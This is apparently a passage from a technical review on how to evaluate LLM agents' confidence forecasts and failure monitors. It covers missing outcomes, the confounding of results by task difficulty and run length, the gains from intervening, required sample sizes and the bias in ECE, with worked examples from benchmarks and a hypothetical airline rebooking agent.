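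That is the right target when the budget is part of the task. An evaluator who uses the shortcut has in effect chosen that target.

The shortcut favours low forecasts and penalises high ones. On the 87 HotpotQA runs, the recalibrated stated confidence had a log score of −0.469 under the shortcut and −0.574 with the estimated chances of success (higher is better). The raw stated confidence was much higher than the recalibrated confidence, and its log score was −1.925 under the shortcut and −1.287 with the estimated chances.

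### The WebShop case

Raghu and colleagues applied the shortcut to WebShop. They excluded the 192 runs that ended in unreadable output, which left 163 completed runs and 145 that reached the 30-step limit. The runs that reached the limit were about three times as long as the completed ones (30.0 steps against 9.9), but average stated confidence differed by only 0.007.

The recalibrated stated confidence had a log score of −0.816 on the completed runs alone. When Raghu and colleagues included the stopped runs, the score rose by 0.159 nats (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188) to −0.657.

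The forecasts were the same in both calculations, so the lower average penalty doesn't reflect better forecasting. The recalibrated forecasts averaged 0.38, and a forecast of 0.38 has a penalty of 0.97 nats if the run succeeds and 0.48 if it fails. Most completed runs succeeded, so their average penalty was high. The shortcut added 145 runs counted as failures, each with a penalty of roughly 0.48, which lowered the average.

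Whether a method's score improved or worsened depended on whether its forecasts were generally low or high, not on how well they separated good runs from bad ones. A constant forecast, which gives every run the same success rate, gained 0.162 nats from the change. Stated confidence gained slightly less, so its advantage over the constant shrank from 0.012 to 0.009 nats. One measure based on token probabilities, with an average forecast of 0.70, lost 2.07 nats.

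The published scores imply that about 118 of the completed runs succeeded, so the agent's success rate varies greatly with the treatment of the other runs:

| Treatment of runs without an outcome | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 118 of 163 (72%) |
| Count budget stops as failures, leave out unreadable output | 118 of 308 (38%) |
| Count them all as failures | 118 of 500 (24%) |

A constant forecast of 0.72 would have scored −0.589 on the completed runs, far better than the recalibrated forecasts, but it would be much too high for a shop that enforces the 30-step limit. Evaluators should publish how many runs ended in each way so that readers can calculate the rate that applies to them.

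### When a forecast ends the run

Missing outcomes are harder to handle when the forecast itself ends the run. Suppose the airline's agent starts 1,000 rebookings, and the harness hands a run to a person whenever the forecast drops below a threshold, which happens 200 times. The airline learns how the agent's other 800 runs end, but not whether the 200 warnings were right. If it counts those 200 runs as failures, every warning will look correct.

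Benchmark records can have the same problem. Shi and colleagues' early-stopping system records its own prediction as the result of each run it cuts short. Scoring the system's predictions against those records would mean comparing the predictions with themselves.

The simplest remedy is to switch the trigger off during evaluation. The harness still computes the forecasts but doesn't act on them, so every run reaches its own outcome. This works well in a simulation, but in live use the airline would have to let the agent continue on 200 rebookings forecast to go wrong.

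A less demanding option is to let a random share of the flagged runs continue. If the harness chooses one in five, 40 of the 200 continue. Suppose 28 of them fail. The airline can then estimate that 70% of the warnings were right, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 84%. To estimate the success rate the agent would have without the trigger, it counts each of the 40 runs five times. If 640 of the 800 unflagged runs succeeded, the estimate is (640 + 5 × 12) / 1,000 = 70%, whereas using only the unflagged runs would give 80%.

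The choice has to be random, because staff who pick the runs to continue will probably favour the promising ones. The harness should make this random choice only once per run. If it chooses again at every warning, a run with three warnings has a 0.8% chance of continuing to the end, and each one that does would have to count 125 times, so a few unusual runs could dominate the result.

Reweighting applies the same idea to data the airline has already collected. For each completed run, the evaluator estimates the chance that a run with that history would have been allowed to finish, and weights the run by the inverse of that chance. Raghu and colleagues recommend this for monitor stops and unreadable output, along with "doubly robust" methods, which add a model of the missing outcomes and work if either model is right. They didn't test either approach.

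Reweighting works only if some runs similar to the stopped ones were allowed to finish. If a strict threshold stops every flagged run, there is nothing to reweight, and the evaluator has to rely entirely on a model of the missing outcomes. Reweighting is more promising when supervisors respond differently to similar runs and record their reasons. Designing a new system to let a random share of flagged runs finish is safer than trying to correct the data afterwards.

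### The expected gain from intervening

Even if the airline knows that its warnings are right 70% of the time, it doesn't yet know whether it should act on them. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) defines the advantage of an intervention i at history h as

Gain(i, h) = E[U | intervene, h] − E[U | continue, h]

where U is the value of the final result, including the cost of intervening. The forecast of success describes only what happens if the agent continues.

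Suppose the agent has a 0.6 chance of success in each of two runs, and both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. In one run it is about to change a seat, which it can easily change back, and in the other it is about to cancel a ticket, which it can't restore. Success is worth 1 in either run, a wrong seat is worth −0.5, and a wrongly cancelled ticket is worth −4. A person would complete either task correctly, but the staff time reduces the value by 0.7, so handing over is worth 0.3.

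| Next action | Value of continuing | Value of handing over | Gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the seat | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Cancel the ticket | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0 | 0.3 | +1.3 |

The airline should let the agent change the seat but stop it from cancelling the ticket, although the risk of failure is 40% in both runs. If the agent has already cancelled the wrong ticket and no other seats are available, the risk is even higher, but handing the run to a person may not help because they can't repair the damage either.

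*Calibration Is Not Control* tested controllers on ALFWorld's household tasks and measured their regret, the value lost relative to the best available action. Changing the training label from failure to the value of intervening reduced regret from 0.513 to 0.094, with the same inputs and the same kind of model.

Interventions can make an agent less successful even when the monitor that triggers them predicts failure well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with and without a monitor that had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. When the monitor predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, this cut the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the version of the monitor. An agent built on Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57% of tasks without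 the monitor, 51% with one version of it, and 49% when the harness intervened equally often but at random. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from the interruptions themselves.

Vasudev and colleagues describe the effect using three rates. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

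p · r − (1 − p) · d

which is positive when p exceeds d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, p was about 0.89, r 0.12 and d 0.56, which predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The full test on 202 tasks also found gains for this agent, including a rise from 5.8% to 8.6% with one type of warning. However, the agent rarely succeeded in the pilot, so the estimate of d comes from very few successes.

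Chance also inflates both r and d, because an agent often gets a different result when it repeats a task. On HotpotQA, always choosing the better of two completed runs would have raised the Qwen agent's success rate from 57% to 68%. This suggests that about a quarter of its failed tasks would succeed on a second attempt without intervention. The overall change in the success rate still fairly measures the monitor's effect, but a single pair of runs can't show that the monitor caused a particular task to succeed.

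*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) judges each intervention only on the information available when it happened. In a test on 50 coding tasks, 109 of 242 interventions were helpful, 106 were neutral and 27 were harmful, and the number of solved tasks rose from 15 to 22. A monitor can therefore help an agent solve more tasks, but the monitor's AUROC and calibration don't measure this effect.

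The airline can measure the gain from handing over a flagged run directly, because it lets a random share of flagged runs continue. In the airline example, 40 flagged runs continue and 160 go to a person, with the groups chosen at random. The difference between their average values, minus the cost of staff time, is an estimate of the gain. With enough runs, the airline can calculate this separately for seat changes and cancellations, and set a different rule for each.

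## Separating real foresight from run length and task difficulty

A forecast of success can have a high AUROC without using any information about the attempt in question. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. One agent attempted each repair ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A forecaster that gives every attempt at the easy repair a 0.9 chance of success, and every attempt at the hard one 0.1, would have an AUROC of 0.90.

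The 20 runs include ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 success-failure pairs. In 81 pairs, the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one, so the forecast ranks them correctly. In one pair, the success comes from the hard task and the failure from the easy one, so the forecast ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 18 pairs each compare two attempts at the same task. Their forecasts are equal, so each pair counts as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, but the AUROC within each task is 0.5.

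These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and would help a developer choose which repair to attempt, but they could not identify the one successful attempt at the hard repair.

If w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task, then

pooled AUROC = w · (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) · (AUROC across tasks)

Here w is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as a benchmark adds tasks. In the collections of repeated runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, fewer than 0.07% of the pairs came from the same model and task. If a monitor went from guessing to perfectly ranking one model's attempts at the same task, the pooled AUROC would change by less than 0.001. On 80,036 runs by a software agent, forecasting each run from the results of the same model's other attempts at the task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

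### How run length enters the score

Run length can have a similar effect. Some methods add up an agent's uncertainty over its steps, or multiply its step confidences. Suppose the airline agent has an uncertainty of 0.1 at every step of every run. A 7-step run then totals 0.7, and a 20-step run totals 2.0. If the long runs usually fail, ranking runs by their total will separate failures from successes well, even though the agent was equally unsure at every step. The average uncertainty per step would be the same for every run, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

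Researchers encountered this problem earlier with single answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty methods on four datasets and four models. One common method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers look less certain.

The labels depended on length too. Many evaluations mark an answer by how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer, and one widely used overlap score favours short answers. Under overlap marking, counting the tokens in an answer was competitive with real uncertainty methods. When language models judged the answers instead, token counting ranked last. The language-model judges also agreed best with human labels for 450 answers.

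Santilli and colleagues prove that anything that affects both the uncertainty estimate and the errors in the labels can cause the same distortion. They suggest that writing style might do this when a language model both states its confidence and judges answers.

Better labels can fix that problem, but they often won't fix the length effect in agent runs. A harness stops an agent that has used up its step budget, and most of those runs really have failed. Length therefore predicts failure, and the evaluator has to check whether the confidence estimate improves on that prediction. The direction of the effect can also vary. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which failed runs were longer than successful ones by the same agent, but often shorter when different agents attempted the same task.

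### Four comparisons

Hathidara points out that a step's confidence can rank correctly because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because the run is at a particular stage. He labels each step with the outcome of its run, then separates these three causes by restricting which steps an AUROC may compare.

| Comparison | Which steps it compares | What can raise the AUROC |
|---|---|---|
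| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Difficulty, position in the run, quality of the attempt |
| Between tasks | The same pairs, after replacing each confidence with the mean for its task | Difficulty |
| Within a task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at one task | Position, quality of the attempt |
| Within a task at the same step | As above, but only steps with the same number | Quality of the attempt |

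The two comparisons within a task are possible only for tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

Alongside these, he reports a position baseline, a forecast that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken and the number it is allowed. His version gives step t the score −t, so earlier steps always rank higher. Over whole runs, this score does well whenever failed runs are longer than successful ones. At the first step, every run has the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

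### One recorded run per task

In his first experiments, Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recorded runs, with a reward that included the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. He tested it on ALFWorld, WebShop and the text adventure TextWorld. He also predicted success from only the step number and the length of the agent's output. For the last two columns, he removed the part of the confidence predictable from these two quantities and computed the AUROC of the remainder.

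| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step number and output length | Remainder, untrained | Remainder, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.534 | 0.626 (0.603–0.649) |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.479 | 0.677 (0.638–0.715) |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.509 | 0.811 (0.712–0.887) |

Training clearly improved the pooled AUROC, but step number and output length achieved a higher AUROC than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. The AUROC that remained after removing their effects suggests that the trained confidence also contains other information. On WebShop, most of the AUROC remained, though this result is based on about 20 successes.

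The improvement was not stable during training. On ALFWorld, the remainder's AUROC was 0.626 after 150 training steps and 0.633 after 300, but 0.534 after 200, which is no better than before training. A useful signal also did not always require training. The untrained model's token entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens, still had AUROCs of 0.707, 0.586 and 0.810 after the same removal. It did better than the trained confidence on ALFWorld and about as well on WebShop.

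The data contain only one run per task, so none of these figures separates task difficulty from the quality of an attempt. The remaining predictive skill could come entirely from recognising hard tasks.

### Several attempts at the same task

In his live experiments, Hathidara had agents attempt each task several times. The table shows results on 128 ALFWorld tasks, with 95% intervals. The last column shows the change after training for one of four versions with different confidence rewards, the one with the largest pooled gain over the first three steps.

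| Comparison | Untrained agent | Position baseline | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 (0.704 to 0.776) | 0.817 | +0.037 (−0.007 to 0.084) |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 (0.640 to 0.733) | 0.499 | +0.101 (0.069 to 0.134) |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 (0.758 to 0.881) | – | +0.072 (0.029 to 0.115) |
| Within a task, first three steps | 0.606 (0.515 to 0.696) | – | −0.092 (−0.262 to 0.062) |
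| Within a task, all steps | 0.651 (0.598 to 0.704) | 0.750 | −0.050 (−0.102 to 0.004) |
| Within a task at the same step | 0.633 (0.565 to 0.715) | 0.500 | +0.035 (−0.060 to 0.140) |

Over whole runs, step count predicted success better than the agent's confidence did, even among attempts at the same task. Comparing attempts at the same task therefore doesn't remove the effect of run length, because failed attempts still last longer. When attempts were compared at the same step, so step count couldn't help, the untrained agent's confidence distinguished successful attempts from failed ones modestly well.

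Training made the agent better at recognising hard tasks, but did not detectably improve its judgement of its own attempts. Before the experiment, Hathidara had chosen within-task AUROC over the first three steps as his main test, and none of the four versions passed it. All four estimates of the change were negative, with intervals that included zero. The estimates used only 7 to 13 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts, so the test could easily have missed a moderate gain.

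The version in the table compares more favourably with an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format, scoring 0.127 higher on the main test (0.062 to 0.189). But that comparison used five tasks, and the difference may be partly because the format-only agent had become worse than the untrained one.

The change is easiest to see at the first step, where every attempt at a task starts from the same observation. The pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, depending on the version, while the within-task AUROC stayed close to chance. After training, the agents' initial confidence was therefore a better predictor of which tasks they were likely to fail. This fits the training method, in which the reward lowered the agent's confidence at every step of a task, including the first, when all attempts at that task failed.

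Hathidara reports better results on TextWorld, where the within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 (0.107 to 0.428) at the first step and by 0.070 (0.010 to 0.130) over the first three. But over the first three steps, the untrained agent scored 0.476 (0.433 to 0.526) and the trained one 0.506 (0.464 to 0.548), so both were about as good as guessing. The agent trained only on format scored 0.517. These results are weak evidence that the agent learned to foresee which attempts would succeed.

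Early predictions also show little foresight within tasks in much larger collections of runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on features such as error messages, repetition and the variety of tools used. For 67,074 software runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67. They also tested the early-stopping system of Shi and colleagues on these runs. Its pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC after one step was 0.49 to 0.52.

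Classifiers that used internal activations did no better in their tests. On software tasks, their average within-task AUROCs were 0.509 and 0.513 for two open models. This makes it more likely that Ruan and colleagues' classifiers, which predicted failure from the first round, mainly recognised hard tasks, although different models and tasks could also explain the difference.

Foresight improved later in some runs. For weaker agents built on Llama-3 models, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, measured on a fixed group of runs lasting at least ten turns. Across 17 models on another benchmark, failures were harder to foresee for more capable agents. Within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than capability, but a monitor that works on a weak agent may not work on a stronger one.

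### Stated confidence against the position baseline

Lin and colleagues used a fitted version of the position baseline, a logistic regression that turns the step number and the share of the budget used into a probability. They always scored it on runs left out of the fitting. Because every run in a test had the same budget, the probability depended only on the step number.

| Test | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, position | Brier score, stated confidence | Brier score, position |
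|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.251 | 0.228 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.300 | 0.168 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.595 | 0.089 |

On ALFWorld, a monitor that only counted steps would have done far better than one that relied on the agent's confidence. Part of the Brier difference is unfair to the agents because the regression had learned the success rate from labelled runs, but this doesn't affect the AUROC.

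Step count predicts failure so well on ALFWorld because harder tasks there take more steps and fail more often. Qwen averaged 16.3 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time. On the hardest type, it averaged 46.1 steps, close to the limit of 50, and succeeded 13.5% of the time.

Run length can make an estimate look informative. For Qwen on ALFWorld, the product of step confidences had an AUROC of 0.732, much higher than the stated forecast's 0.533. But the product falls with almost every step, and it ranked no better than the step number (difference −0.016, interval −0.044 to 0.014).

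A step's position in a run can also make an estimate look worse than it is. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that steps of failed runs usually had higher confidence than steps of successful ones. Llama's average forecast was higher late in its runs, and nearly all its late steps belonged to runs that failed. This alone could push the pooled AUROC well below 0.5. The forecasts might still rank two runs correctly at the same step, but only a separate AUROC for each step would show this.

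By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence ranked its HotpotQA runs better than the position baseline did, and the difference remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The runs were short and varied little in length, so the baseline had an AUROC of 0.495. The stated confidence still had a worse Brier score than the baseline, by 0.054 (0.031 to 0.081). For the Qwen model on the same questions, the small ranking advantage in the table was not significant after such a correction.

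An agent's confidence can therefore be more or less informative than its step number, depending on the model and the task. Confidence that predicts worse than the step number may still be useful, because the two may contain different information. An evaluator can check by fitting one predictor to the step number alone and another to both, then comparing them on new runs. This is fairer than removing everything the step number explains, since a good forecast should fall when an agent has nearly exhausted its budget.

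### Why the baseline can't use the final length

The position baseline has to use only the number of steps taken so far, because the final step count often predicts the outcome. On HotpotQA, the Qwen agent succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps but only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. When Lin and colleagues added the final step count to the baseline, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645.

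The leak was much worse on ALFWorld, where adding the final length raised the AUROC for Llama by 0.217, to about 0.98. Runs that end before step 50 have usually succeeded and runs that end at step 50 have usually failed, so the final length is a close proxy for the label. A method that uses only information available during the run would look poor against this baseline.

Checkpoints placed at a fraction of the run can also leak its final length. Suppose an agent's confidence falls by 0.01 at every step, whatever happens. A quarter of the way through, it has fallen by 0.02 in an eight-step run and by 0.10 in a 40-step run. If long runs fail more often, confidence at this checkpoint will appear to predict failure, although it reflects only the final length.

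Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this effect by rebuilding a published failure predictor. Its AUROC was 0.630 when they placed the checkpoint at 25% of each run, but 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it a similar amount of history. The run's final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614. Li and colleagues' halfway results could contain the same leak, since they also placed checkpoints by the fraction of the run completed. But those AUROCs were at most about 0.6, so removing a leak would hardly change the conclusion that early confidence was weak.

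### Is difficulty a confound?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues argue that a monitor meant to interrupt failing runs should distinguish them from successful runs of the same task. If it only detects that a task is hard, the developer could have used that information before the run started and skipped the run.

The opposing argument is that a forecast should use the whole history, including the task. An agent is right to give a hard task a forecast of 0.1. If it ignored difficulty, it would have to give easy and hard tasks the same forecast and would be wrong about both. Repeated attempts at the same task are also rare in live use. Each of the airline's customers brings a different booking, so the airline nearly always compares runs of different tasks.

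Judging the difficulty of a new task is a useful ability for an agent. It is also harder than the AUROC of 0.945 suggests, because that forecaster used the results of other attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on the same runs when they used only the text of the software problem and the name of its repository. They cite a stronger predictor by Ge and colleagues that reached 0.786 on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks from the problem statement alone.

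The within-task comparison also ignores information that the agent would learn on every attempt at a task. Suppose the airline agent looks up the booking and finds that the fare can't be changed. It would find this on every attempt, so lowering its forecast in response can't improve the AUROC within the task. The lower forecast is still useful, because the airline didn't know about the fare when the run began and can still hand the customer to a person before anything goes wrong.

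Hathidara's untrained agent began to distinguish tasks by difficulty only after the environment had responded. In a check on 64 tasks, with the randomness in its output switched off, its first-step confidence was exactly 0.50 every time.

Difficulty therefore confounds the claim that a monitor can detect an attempt going wrong, but not the claim that a forecast gives the chance of success. One useful test of a monitor is how much the run so far adds to what the developer could have known beforehand. In one test by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, forecasts based on other attempts at the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.894 and a Brier score of 0.103. Adding features of the current run raised the AUROC to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103. The current run alone gave an AUROC of 0.726, and a developer without earlier attempts would depend much more on it.

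Li and colleagues sorted their research agents' questions into groups of similar difficulty. In every group, confidence became more closely related to correctness after an agent's last change of approach, which suggests that confidence reflects some information beyond question difficulty. This is weaker evidence than comparing attempts at the same question, because questions within a group can still differ.

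### Matching the comparison to the decision

| Decision | Comparison that tests the estimate |
|---|---|
| Which tasks to give the agent | Between tasks, before the first step |
| Which finished runs people should check | Pooled, with one final estimate per run |
| Which of several attempts at one task to submit | Within a task, with one final estimate per attempt |
| Whether to abandon an attempt and try again | Within a task at the same step |
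| Whether to hand an unfinished run to a person | Across tasks at the same step, against a forecast made at the start |

The distinction matters when deciding whether to restart. If the current attempt has a chance c of success and a new one has a chance q, restarting changes the chance of success by q − c. A forecaster that reports only task difficulty always estimates c = q. It gives the current attempt at the hard repair a 0.1 chance of success and would give a new attempt the same, so its low forecast is no reason to restart.

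Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared two of these uses by replaying recorded software runs under a fixed token budget. In one test, they ranked 500 tasks by how often a different model had solved them relative to the average number of tokens they used. With two million tokens, the agent solved an average of 166.6 tasks in this order and 53.0 when it took the tasks in turn. It solved 172.9 under a policy that used its true success rates. Estimates of difficulty were therefore very useful for deciding how to allocate tokens, though the ranking also relied on recorded token use, which a developer wouldn't have for new tasks.

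Stopping unpromising runs was much less useful. On 250 tasks with another model, adding a monitor that could end a run after five turns lowered the average number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, though every interval included zero. Simulations suggested that stopping early would help only if the monitor had a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 at a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 at five million. The real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

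Those thresholds apply when the goal is to save tokens. An airline that wants to avoid wrongly cancelling tickets could benefit from a much weaker monitor, because handing a few good runs to staff does little harm compared with one cancellation it can't undo.

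## How many trajectories are needed and what they cost

A test with thousands of steps can contain very little evidence, because all the steps in a run share one outcome. An evaluator who records a forecast at 30 checkpoints in each of 100 runs has 3,000 forecasts but only 100 outcomes. If half the runs succeed, the 95% margin on the success rate is about 10 percentage points. Treating the checkpoints as 3,000 independent results would wrongly shrink that margin to 1.8 points.

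The size of the mistake from resampling checkpoints instead of whole runs depends on the score and the length of the runs. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues got a margin of error on the pooled calibration error of ±0.032 by resampling whole runs and ±0.027 by resampling checkpoints. The two margins are close mainly because the runs averaged only 3.2 steps.

### Repeated attempts at one task

Two attempts at the same task also provide less evidence than attempts at two different tasks, because an easy task tends to succeed both times and a hard one to fail both times. Let m be the number of attempts per task and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task. For estimating the success rate, n runs are then worth

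n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. The ALFWorld test by Lin and colleagues had 512 runs, with about four attempts per game. With exactly four attempts and a correlation of 0.5, those runs would be worth 512 / 2.5, or about 205 independent ones.

The correlation is larger when tasks differ more in difficulty. It is 0.64 for the two software repairs that an agent solves 90% and 10% of the time. If the evaluator wants to learn how often the agent succeeds on repairs in general, 20 attempts split evenly between these two therefore give about as much information as three independent runs. If the evaluator cares only about these two repairs, all 20 attempts count in full.

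A good forecaster reduces the overlap. The signed gap depends on the errors c − Y, and a forecaster that gives the two repairs 0.9 and 0.1 has already accounted for their difficulty. Its remaining errors are unrelated between attempts, so each run counts as one independent observation. A forecaster that gives every run 0.5 does not reduce the overlap.

### Sample sizes for common questions

To estimate a success rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385, independent runs. A calibration curve with ten bins requires a success rate for each bin, so the same precision in every bin takes about 3,850 runs if they are spread evenly across the bins. Fewer may be enough, because success rates near 0 or 1 take fewer runs to estimate. If the forecaster is calibrated and the bins are centred on 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95,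 the total falls to about 2,570, but the evaluator would have to put more runs in the middle bins.

Detecting that something is wrong often takes fewer runs than measuring it precisely. A test has 80% power for a given error if it would detect an error of that size four times out of five. For a signed gap δ, this requires about

n = 2.8² × 0.25 / δ²

independent runs, where 0.25 is the approximate variance of the forecast errors. A similar calculation for AUROC uses the standard error of a score that carries no information, √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)), with n₁ successes and n₀ failures.

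| Aim | Independent runs needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a signed gap of 30 points | 22 |
| Detect a signed gap of 10 points | 196 |
| Detect a signed gap of 5 points | 784 |
| Distinguish an AUROC of 0.60 from guessing, if 50% of runs fail | 262 |
| The same, if 10% of runs fail | 726 |
| The same, if 3.5% of runs fail | 1,930 |

Detecting overconfidence as severe as Kaddour and colleagues found therefore takes few runs. Detecting weak ranking ability takes far more, especially when one outcome is rare. The last three rows correspond to 131, 73 and 68 failures, so the number of failures matters much more than the total number of runs.

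A benchmark therefore becomes less useful for testing confidence estimates as agents approach a perfect score. Kimi-K2.5 failed only four of 114 runs on the telecom tasks. With so few failures, random confidence scores would have an AUROC between about 0.21 and 0.79 in 95% of such tests. Oh, Park and colleagues reported values of 0.58 to 0.66 there, which are consistent with guessing. Running the same tasks again would add failures slowly, and most of them would probably come from the same few tasks.

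A small set of runs gives an imprecise AUROC even when successes and failures are both common. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a run by how much more probable its tokens are under a trained model than under an earlier version of that model. On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, this score had an AUROC of 0.865 for a small Gemma model, compared with 0.840 for the best baseline. The model solved 17 of the 50 tasks, so each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.12. The difference between them can be estimated more precisely because both scores used the same runs, but 50 runs are still too few to tell whether a difference of 0.025 is real.

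They also chose the best way of combining token scores for each application, which can inflate results on small sets. If a researcher tried ten unrelated and useless scores on these 50 runs, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.63 on average. But Oh, Li and colleagues report that one fixed rule for all settings still did better than the baselines, so selection is less likely to explain their whole result.

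Fewer runs reach late checkpoints. Only 15 of the 300 HotpotQA runs reached step 6, so getting 385 runs to that step would take about 7,700 in total. Those 15 runs are far too few to draw a calibration curve, but they are enough to show severe overconfidence. The mean forecast was 45%, and two of the runs succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of 4% to 38% for the success rate.

When tasks are longer, more runs reach a given step. In ALFWorld, 68% of Qwen's runs and 75% of Llama's lasted at least 20 steps, so getting 385 runs that reach step 20 would take about 570 runs with Qwen and 515 with Llama. But nearly all of Llama's late steps came from failing runs, which leaves few successful runs for comparison.

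### Why a perfect forecaster has a positive ECE

ECE averages the absolute gaps between forecasts and success rates, so random variation pushes it upwards. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 300 forecasts that fall evenly into ten bins, each bin has 30 runs. In the bin around 0.45, the observed success rate has a standard error of 0.09, so it will typically differ from the forecast by about 0.07. Averaged over all ten bins, the expected ECE is 0.058, although the true error is zero.

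| Runs, spread evenly over ten bins | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 3,000 | 0.018 |

This bias also favours uninformative forecasters. A constant forecast of 0.4 puts all 300 runs in one bin and, if the true success rate is 0.4, has an expected ECE of only 0.023. An evaluator who compared the two forecasters by ECE would usually prefer the constant one, although both are perfectly calibrated and only the other distinguishes between runs.

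The bias matters a great deal for ECE values such as 0.05, which researchers often present as nearly perfect, and for differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods. It hardly matters for large values such as Kaddour and colleagues' 0.42 on 100 runs, which can't be noise.

One remedy is to subtract the expected noise, which is simplest with squared gaps because the observed squared gap in a bin equals, on average, the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed success rate. Suppose a bin has 30 runs, a mean forecast of 0.70 and 24 successes. The squared gap is 0.10² = 0.0100, and the estimated variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 29 = 0.0055. Subtracting the variance leaves 0.0045, so the estimated gap is √0.0045 = 0.067 instead of 0.10.

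The debiased estimate will be negative in some bins. The evaluator should keep these values when averaging over bins, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the bias. If the data include several attempts per task, the variance estimate also has to account for the correlation between them. Debiasing makes the estimate correct on average, but a single small test still gives a noisy result.

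A second remedy is to compare the observed ECE with simulated values. The evaluator keeps the real forecasts, draws an artificial outcome for each run with the stated probability, and calculates the ECE. Repeating this several thousand times shows what values a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get with the same forecasts and number of runs. If 30% of the simulated values are higher than the observed one, the test provides no real evidence of miscalibration. For a running forecast, all checkpoints in a simulated run must share one outcome, or the simulation will wrongly treat them as independent.

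Lin and colleagues used such a reference to check whether calibration on HotpotQA was worse at some steps than at others. For stated confidence, the largest ECE at any single step was 0.289, or 2.3 times the pooled value. This ratio is consistent with noise, because the largest of several noisy values is usually well above the pooled one. In 20,000 simulations of a forecaster calibrated at every step, the median ratio was 2.2, and 95% of the ratios lay between 1.13 and 5.02. After recalibration, the observed ratio rose to 9.3, which noise can't plausibly explain. The signed gaps had shown the drift from underconfidence to overconfidence without this reference.

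### Resampling runs and refitting methods

Margins of error for scores such as TC-ECE have no simple formula, so evaluators usually compute them with a bootstrap. They draw 300 runs at random, with replacement, from the 300 they have and recalculate the score. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Each run is drawn with all its checkpoints. If the data include repeated attempts at the same task, evaluators draw whole tasks instead of individual runs.

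Some methods have to learn from labelled runs before they can forecast, so their scores vary with both the runs used for fitting and those used for testing. The evaluator therefore has to refit the method each time the runs are resampled. All copies of a run must stay on the same side of the split between fitting and testing, or the method will be tested on runs it has already seen.

The effect on the HotpotQA results was large:

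| Method | TC-ECE | Interval without refitting | Interval with refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.125 | 0.102 to 0.165 | 0.102 to 0.165 |
| Recalibrated stated confidence | 0.028 | 0.018 to 0.076 | 0.017 to 0.133 |
| Position baseline | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.083 | 0.025 to 0.127 |

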